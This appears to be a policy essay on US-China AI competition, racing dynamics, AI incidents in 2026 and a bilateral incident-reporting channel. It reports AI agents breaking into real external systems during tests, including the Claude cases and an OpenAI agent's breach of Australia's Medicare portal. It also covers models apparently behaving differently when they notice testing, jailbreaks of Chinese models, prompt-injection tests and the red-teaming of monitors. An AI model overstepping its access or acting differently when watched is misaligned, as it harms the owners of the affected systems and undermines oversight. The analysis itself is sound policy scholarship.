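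If Graylin is right, the pressure to catch up may explain less about Chinese risk-taking at the frontier than Drexel and Kelley supposed in 2023. Accidents would still be a danger, because a country that quickly puts AI into factories, hospitals and government offices has many chances to integrate it badly. People disagree about how far China has got with adoption. In a discussion for the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), recorded in October, the economist Martin Chorzempa gave reasons to think China is not as far ahead in adoption as many people assume.

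Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, accepts that there is a competition but doubts that anyone will win it outright. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), he predicts "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States leads in the most advanced models and services while China spreads cheaper technology and applies AI to machines and infrastructure. He still wants the United States to compete. His claim is about how long and how wide a lead could be, so it would hold even if every warning about Chinese safety were correct.

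Estimates of the current gap vary, but all are in months. In November 2025 Kahl put the leading Chinese laboratories about six months behind (Chivvis and Kahl 2025, *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race*). In the spring of 2026 Graylin estimated that the gap had shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three. By mid-2026 he was describing a new Chinese model as "a few months behind", although its developer, a food delivery company, had trained it entirely on Huawei chips. He disputes claims that China owes most of its progress to stolen technology or to distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), since about half of the world's AI researchers come from China.

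The American advantage in computing power is much larger. Kahl said in 2025 that about 75 percent of the world's high-end AI computing was in the United States or run by American companies, compared with about 15 percent for China, and that China was probably years behind in chips. This advantage gives the United States an obvious way to try to extend its lead, but it has not so far produced a similar advantage in models.

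### Drexel's reply

Drexel anticipated part of the objection in *Promethean Rivalry*, his CNAS report of April 2025, where he answered AI safety advocates who fear that a race for supremacy will undermine responsible development. Khlaaf and Myers West, by contrast, count AI safety organisations among the promoters of the race. Drexel has not replied to them by name, and Graylin and Kahl were not writing about him.

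Drexel replies that the race is "unavoidably already underway, with no better feasible alternatives". He adds that near-equal American and Chinese capabilities would themselves be dangerous because, with a China unwilling to cooperate, they would probably set off a race to the bottom in the norms that govern military AI, surveillance, genetic engineering and catastrophic risk. A large American lead would let the United States set those norms.

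Although a race has begun, how fast to run it is still an open question. Graylin says the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have said they would like to slow down but cannot because China would not. He calls this reasoning "complete BS", arguing that Beijing regulates its AI companies more heavily than Washington or Brussels does. Chinese rules require companies to register their models and submit them for checks before release. Drexel and Kelley pointed out that many of these checks concern political content, but they still take time, and Chinese companies have kept narrowing the gap.

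Kahl and Mitre propose a course between racing and stopping in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. Much like Drexel, they want strict export controls and better security at American laboratories, but they would add narrow cooperation with China, starting with information on AI incidents and good safety practice. Drexel expects little from such talks, so he differs from them mainly on what China would agree to. Anthropic argues that a large American lead would make it easier to engage Chinese experts on safety, but the company would also profit from policies that hold back its Chinese rivals.

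Drexel's claim about near-parity had little research behind it. The draft paper *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) notes that many studies had linked competition to risk-taking, but that nobody had adequately examined how competing states' relative positions affect the risks they take.

### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman examined a similar question in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress equals its capability minus its safety level. The team with the most progress wins. Its safety level is the probability that its AI works safely, and if the AI does not, everyone suffers a disaster.

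A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose hostility is 0.5, the leader's capability is 0.6 and the follower's is 0.5, and both teams know this. The leader can choose a safety level of 0.2 and the follower 0.1. Both then have progress of 0.4, and the leader wins the tie. The follower could win by cutting its safety slightly, but its payoff would then be just under 0.1, and it gets 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1, when the leader wins. If the leader raised its safety level, it would lose, and its payoff would fall from 0.2 to 0.05. Neither team gains by changing its choice, and the probability of disaster is 80 percent.

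In general, the highest safety level the leader can sustain is its lead divided by hostility, up to a maximum of 1. Riskier outcomes can also be stable, but the table gives the probability of disaster in the safest stable outcome.

| Leader's advantage | Hostility 0.25 | Hostility 0.5 | Hostility 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

In the model, the danger is greatest when the teams are close, which supports Drexel's view of near-parity. In the example, the follower is also less careful than the leader, as Drexel and Kelley expected of a challenger. Once the lead is at least as large as hostility, the follower gains nothing by cutting safety. This is one answer to how far behind a challenger must fall before it stops taking more risks.

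But the critics can point out that, in the formula, halving hostility reduces the danger exactly as much as doubling the lead. In *Promethean Rivalry* Drexel warns that failure could mean "surrendering humanity's technological future to a brutal authoritarian regime". In the model, a government that believes this has a hostility close to 1 and should accept a high risk of disaster to avoid losing. Drexel may be right about how bad a Chinese victory would be, but persuading more Americans of it would make the race more dangerous unless the lead also grew.

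Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that knowledge of capabilities tends to increase the danger. When hostility is 0.5 and each team's capability can be anything from 0 to 0.5, the probability of disaster is 50 percent if neither team knows even its own capability. If both teams know both capabilities, it averages 67 percent, because many races turn out to be close. More knowledge does not always increase the danger, though, since the probability is 78 percent if each team knows only its own capability. American and Chinese developers know a good deal about each other from public benchmarks and open models.

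The model takes each team's capability as given, so it does not account for what it takes to gain a lead. More chips or better researchers would raise a country's capability, while weaker safety rules would only lower its safety level, which is the danger the model describes. Drexel's recommendations on computing power, data and talent are therefore easier to defend than the lobbying against SB 1047. The model also assumes a single winner whose AI decides everything. If Graylin is right that there is no finish line, both countries will keep running powerful systems, and a careless one could cause an accident even if it is behind.

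### Drexel's position in 2026

Drexel has since moved closer to Graylin and Kahl on how long a lead could last. *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (Drexel, June 2026) describes three ways the rivalry could determine the values that AI spreads. In the first, "breakaway tech dominance", one country gains a decisive technical lead and its values spread as a result. In the second, "encoded values", countries compete to spread systems with their own values built in, as China does when it requires AI to uphold "core socialist values". In the third, "emergent control regimes", rivals gradually develop shared rules out of self-interest, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons.

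He sees some truth in all three but thinks Washington pays too much attention to breakaway dominance. He writes that Chinese laboratories trail by only months and that neither country is likely to keep a lead large enough to spread its values unchallenged for long. Like Graylin, he cites America's four-year nuclear monopoly. He argues that clever nuclear diplomacy did more than nuclear superiority to defeat the Soviet Union. He wants more effort on encoded values and diplomacy, and proposes a presidential council or congressional commission to work out what democratic AI should be for.

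This is partly a change of emphasis. In 2025 he already warned against a narrow focus on technical superiority and proposed a similar council, but he also called for "decisive technical superiority", which he now thinks is unlikely to last. His view of diplomacy has changed less than the essay's praise for arms control might suggest. He dismisses meetings of scientists and exchanges on red-teaming as idealistic, and prefers controls that would also give the United States an advantage. He names AI-assisted genetic engineering and the use of AI in high-risk industries as promising subjects.

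Drexel does not write about AI accidents in the essay, although they were the starting point of his argument in 2023. He says that American companies give safety much more attention than Chinese ones do, but he does not discuss censorship of failures or officials who hide bad news. He complains that the race distracts Americans from the contest over values, and he does not consider whether it makes developers careless. Hudson Institute also lists him as a speaker at its 2 November 2026 conference on AI and national security, which covered open models, governance and military competition with China.

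The essay leaves a gap in Drexel's earlier reply to the critics. In 2025 he argued that near-parity would cause a race to the bottom and that a large lead was the way to avoid it. If such a lead is unlikely to last, the United States needs another protection against that race. A lead too small for lasting dominance might still give American developers time for safety work, but Drexel does not say how large it must be. Shared controls could also help. He now takes them more seriously, but he discusses them as a way to shape AI's values and gain an advantage over China.

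## Accidents, disclosure and US-China dialogue in 2026

The best-known AI incidents of 2026 happened at American companies. By mid-October Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed more than twenty cases of their models misbehaving. In several, the models broke into real outside systems. Drexel and Kelley had expected the danger to be greatest in China, but they had also expected China to hide its failures, so comparing public cases can't settle whether they were right. How Chinese laboratories and regulators handle safety is better evidence.

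### Chinese institutions and safeguards

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces Chinese concern about advanced AI to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. The subject gained standing in 2023, when prominent Chinese figures took part in the British AI summit and signed a global statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In February 2025 some of the same circle launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which they describe as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Singer and colleagues think these experts are genuinely worried about catastrophe, and they see a speech by Xi Jinping as a sign that the group may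 be influencing the leadership.

CnAISDA's main job, however, is to represent China abroad. It is a coalition of existing bodies and, unlike the British and American institutes, does not test frontier models itself. Several of its members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests cover risks ranging from harm to China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, though the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear. As of mid-2025, CnAISDA's work had not led to rules requiring rigorous safety tests of Chinese frontier models. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government backs it mostly to secure a place in international discussions.

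Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for CNAS, calls China's required pre-release registration and checks "an instrument of political control" rather than safety in the Western sense. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article, is more favourable, pointing out that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's own framework calls for tests of extreme risks before release and that Chinese frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents. Both descriptions can be true, because a company may have to report a failure to the state at once and still have no duty, or no permission, to tell anyone else. The United States has asked for less on testing. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access before release.

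Tests of the finished models support Drexel's low opinion of Chinese safeguards. Remler cites a finding that AI agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The figure comes from US government tests of an earlier DeepSeek model in 2025, in which testers planted instructions in material the agent would read while doing another task. These tests are closer to the problem of accidents than the misuse tests that Knight and Singer cite, because the agent's user loses control of it without doing anything wrong.

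Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, also found the safeguards weak. He and his colleagues got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max to give instructions for making drugs and explosives by using a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. When they tried it on OpenAI, the company closed their accounts after one attempt. Colville also noticed that DeepSeek's technical papers report that users could get round its model's controls up to three times as often as those of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a separate "risk control system" solves the problem, but his tests on its website cast doubt on that. Still, DeepSeek published the figure, which a developer intent on hiding its weaknesses would have left out.

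### A self-driving car in Hunan

Chinese journalists have reported at least one serious accident. In late 2025 a test vehicle belonging to Hello Auto, the new self-driving arm of a bike-sharing company, ran over two pedestrians on a city street in Hunan. Industry insiders told Caixin Media that it was China's first serious self-driving accident. According to China Media Project, Jiemian News reported that the company had been in a collision two weeks earlier, and quoted an insider who said six months was too short to collect the road data it needed. Hello had announced plans for 70,000 vehicles by 2027.

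The haste fits Drexel's picture, but it came from a start-up entering a crowded market, and American companies have behaved in much the same way. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a woman along a San Francisco street. Cruise left the dragging out of a report to federal regulators, but American institutions uncovered the omission. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and the company later admitted to filing a false report. In Hunan the press helped expose the failure, as it had after the Wenzhou rail collision, and again the accident had happened in front of bystanders. That kind of exposure does not happen when a model misbehaves on a company's own servers, where there are no bystanders.

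### The American incidents

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains that staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The company also faulted the models, judging that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN (August 2026) and The Indian Express (September 2026) reported.

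OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026).

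Judged by known harm, most of these incidents were near-misses, and none came close to what Drexel and Withers call a catastrophe. But they show that failures of the kind Drexel described in 2023 occur even at companies that pay more attention to safety than most. The Anthropic cases combined two of the dangers he described, because people had set up the test badly and the models behaved worse than their makers wanted.

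It is harder to say how much commercial competition had to do with it, since a configuration mistake can happen in an unhurried laboratory. The best evidence of a shortcut is in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), which describes three weeks of tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with deep access to OpenAI. When the work began, OpenAI was not monitoring its agents during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward. That is a surprising gap at a leading developer, but METR's finding does not establish that the company left it open to save time. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations gave a clearer case of haste, from outside the laboratories, in a discussion published as *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026). She said that developers and officials,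 in the rush to build, had cast aside existing permitting rules that would have protected people living near a data centre in Memphis.

### Whether openness led to correction

Drexel and Kelley argued in 2023 that bad news in an open society causes alarm, which leads to better rules. Outside evaluators came closest to producing that result in 2026. OpenAI reported in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published an account of one of its tests, in which an Anthropic model had attacked a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often. Their output also mentioned being tested more often, so part of the improvement may disappear when a model does not detect that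 it is being tested.

The press and politicians reacted quickly, but new laws take longer. Justin Hendrix, who moderated the Washington discussion on 11 September, read out recent headlines about a senator pressing OpenAI over its model's hack of Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and about Congress "suddenly waking up". He said members were rapidly putting out bills. Some reporting rules already existed. GCSP lists California's SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents, and New York's RAISE Act, which gives them about 72 hours to do so. California's definition of a critical safety incident depends largely on death, injury or a raised risk of catastrophe, so a data breach with minor effects would probably not qualify.

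Voluntary disclosure filled part of the gap. Outsiders learned a great deal from it, and no law required OpenAI to publish most of its 19 cases. But a company that discloses voluntarily chooses which cases to publish and when. The Australians, who had the strongest claim to know about the Medicare breach, waited about three months to learn of it.

### Why public incidents are a poor count

The number of incidents that outsiders hear about depends on how many systems a country runs, how often each one fails, how often someone notices, and how often someone makes the failure public. Drexel's claim that accidents are more likely in China concerns the first two factors. His claim about censorship concerns the last and, if correct, makes the claim about accidents very difficult to check.

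The table shows how much difference this makes. It gives the probability that outsiders hear of none of a country's incidents, assuming each has the same chance of becoming public, independently of the others.

| Incidents that occurred | 5% chance that each becomes public | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 33% | 3% |
| 20 | 36% | 1% | under 0.01% |
| 50 | 8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

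If half of all incidents became public, an absence of reports would be strong evidence that a country had very few. If only 5 percent did, a country with 20 serious incidents would have a better than one-in-three chance of appearing to have had none. Nobody knows the true percentage for Chinese AI laboratories. Disclosures are also not independent of one another, because one instruction from the censors could hide a whole category of incidents.

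Conversely, a long list of incidents can make an industry look more dangerous than it is. NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots, controllers and others since 1976 and now receives roughly 100,000 a year. Aviation specialists take that as a sign that people are willing to report, not that American aircraft are unusually dangerous. American AI companies also have more capable models than their Chinese rivals and give outside evaluators some access, so their list of incidents would be longer even if they were just as careful. The record of 2026 therefore neither confirms nor refutes the claim that accidents are more frequent in China.

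Chinese laboratories are more transparent than American ones in one respect. Foreign researchers can download their open models and look for flaws without the developer's permission, but they need the company's permission to study the inside of a leading American model. Access to a model helps researchers find its weaknesses, but doesn't show them what an agent has done inside the company that built it. The US government has made little use of this access. Remler found that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, and that it had been slow to release them.

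### The September agreement

By 2026 the United States and China had gone more than two years without official talks on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* reports that the dialogue begun in Geneva did not survive the change of US administration. Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks when they met in Beijing in May. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called the gap remarkable given the growing number of incidents involving frontier systems. Before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, economic officials met in New York and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

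Both governments put the result in writing, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two nearly identical texts side by side. The American text calls AI "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it, and schedules the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese text says "in November". Each commits the two countries to a dialogue on risks and benefits and, in a single sentence, to "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the channel seventh of the eight. Neither government's text defines an incident, requires anyone to report one or sets a deadline for reporting.

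The other known details about the channel come from speeches. On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the American side, described it as a direct line for the two countries to alert each other to serious incidents. He also expected them to share good practice on testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

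Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Voice of America (November 2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that China's account referred more generally to keeping AI "always under human control", and that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

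If Bessent's account is right, Shenzhen went further than the 2024 Lima statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons but was in writing. Human control is also only a partial protection against accidents, because a person can still approve a strike on the advice of a faulty system.

### What a warning has to get through

An incident channel works only if someone notices the failure and reports it upward, the government decides to tell its rival, and the rival believes the warning. Even if each of these four steps succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, only about 41 percent of warnings would get through.

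Drexel's view of Chinese safety culture implies that Chinese engineers will often miss a failure or notice it but not treat it as a hazard. The weak safeguards in Chinese models make this plausible. But METR's findings at OpenAI show that a rich American company can also run agents without a monitor.

Drexel is most specific about reporting upward, where he expects frightened subordinates to keep bad news from Beijing. A case from 2021 complicates this. An engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used on servers worldwide, and the company told the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months because the company had been slow to report the flaw to it. Chinese technology companies therefore have a strong reason to report some dangers to the state, and to do so before telling foreigners.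 But Drexel's argument concerns admitting that one's own model has escaped control, which is harder than reporting a flaw in somebody else's software.

In the Medicare case, reporting depended on a private American company, OpenAI. Whether OpenAI was slow to notice the breach or slow to disclose it, Australia, an ally with good relations with Washington, spent the summer unaware that the company's agent had entered a government health system. An official channel to Beijing could not have helped if the American government had been equally uninformed.

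Drexel's case is strongest on whether a government will tell a rival about an accident. In January 2020 the Chinese leadership knew how serious the outbreak was and kept quiet for six days, and the September texts would not oblige it to act differently next time. A confidential channel removes one motive for silence, since Beijing could warn Washington without telling its own public. Fear of looking weak would remain, and Americans can feel it too. *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race. Officials who believe that will be reluctant to tell China that an American laboratory has lost control of its best model, partly because the details might show what the model can do.

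The rival then has to believe the message. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a participant named Edelman describes the AI dialogue as one of mutual interest, not mutual trust. Chinese experts worry about the same problem. CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, warns that one country could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for intentional escalation. Some messages are easier to believe than others. If China warned that a Chinese agent was spreading through hospital networks, American engineers could look for it, and Beijing would gain little by inventing an embarrassing incident. A message that an intrusion was an accident is much harder to check, and a real attacker would send the same one.

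A telephone link between militaries also depends on both sides being willing to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had long had such a link.

Nuclear accidents offer a model for a more exact agreement. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention on early notification that specifies which accidents a country must report and what facts it must give, such as the time, place and likely release of radiation. China and the United States are both parties. GCSP proposes a common definition of AI incidents that would include the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), harmful autonomous cyberattacks and a significant loss of control. Countries would have about 72 hours to report them. Samm Sacks told ThePrint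 that even a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start.

The channel matters as much for American failures as for Chinese ones. Scott Singer said in the same article that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. If the agent that entered the Medicare portal in June had entered a Chinese government system instead, Beijing might have had to judge for itself, for three months, whether it was under attack.
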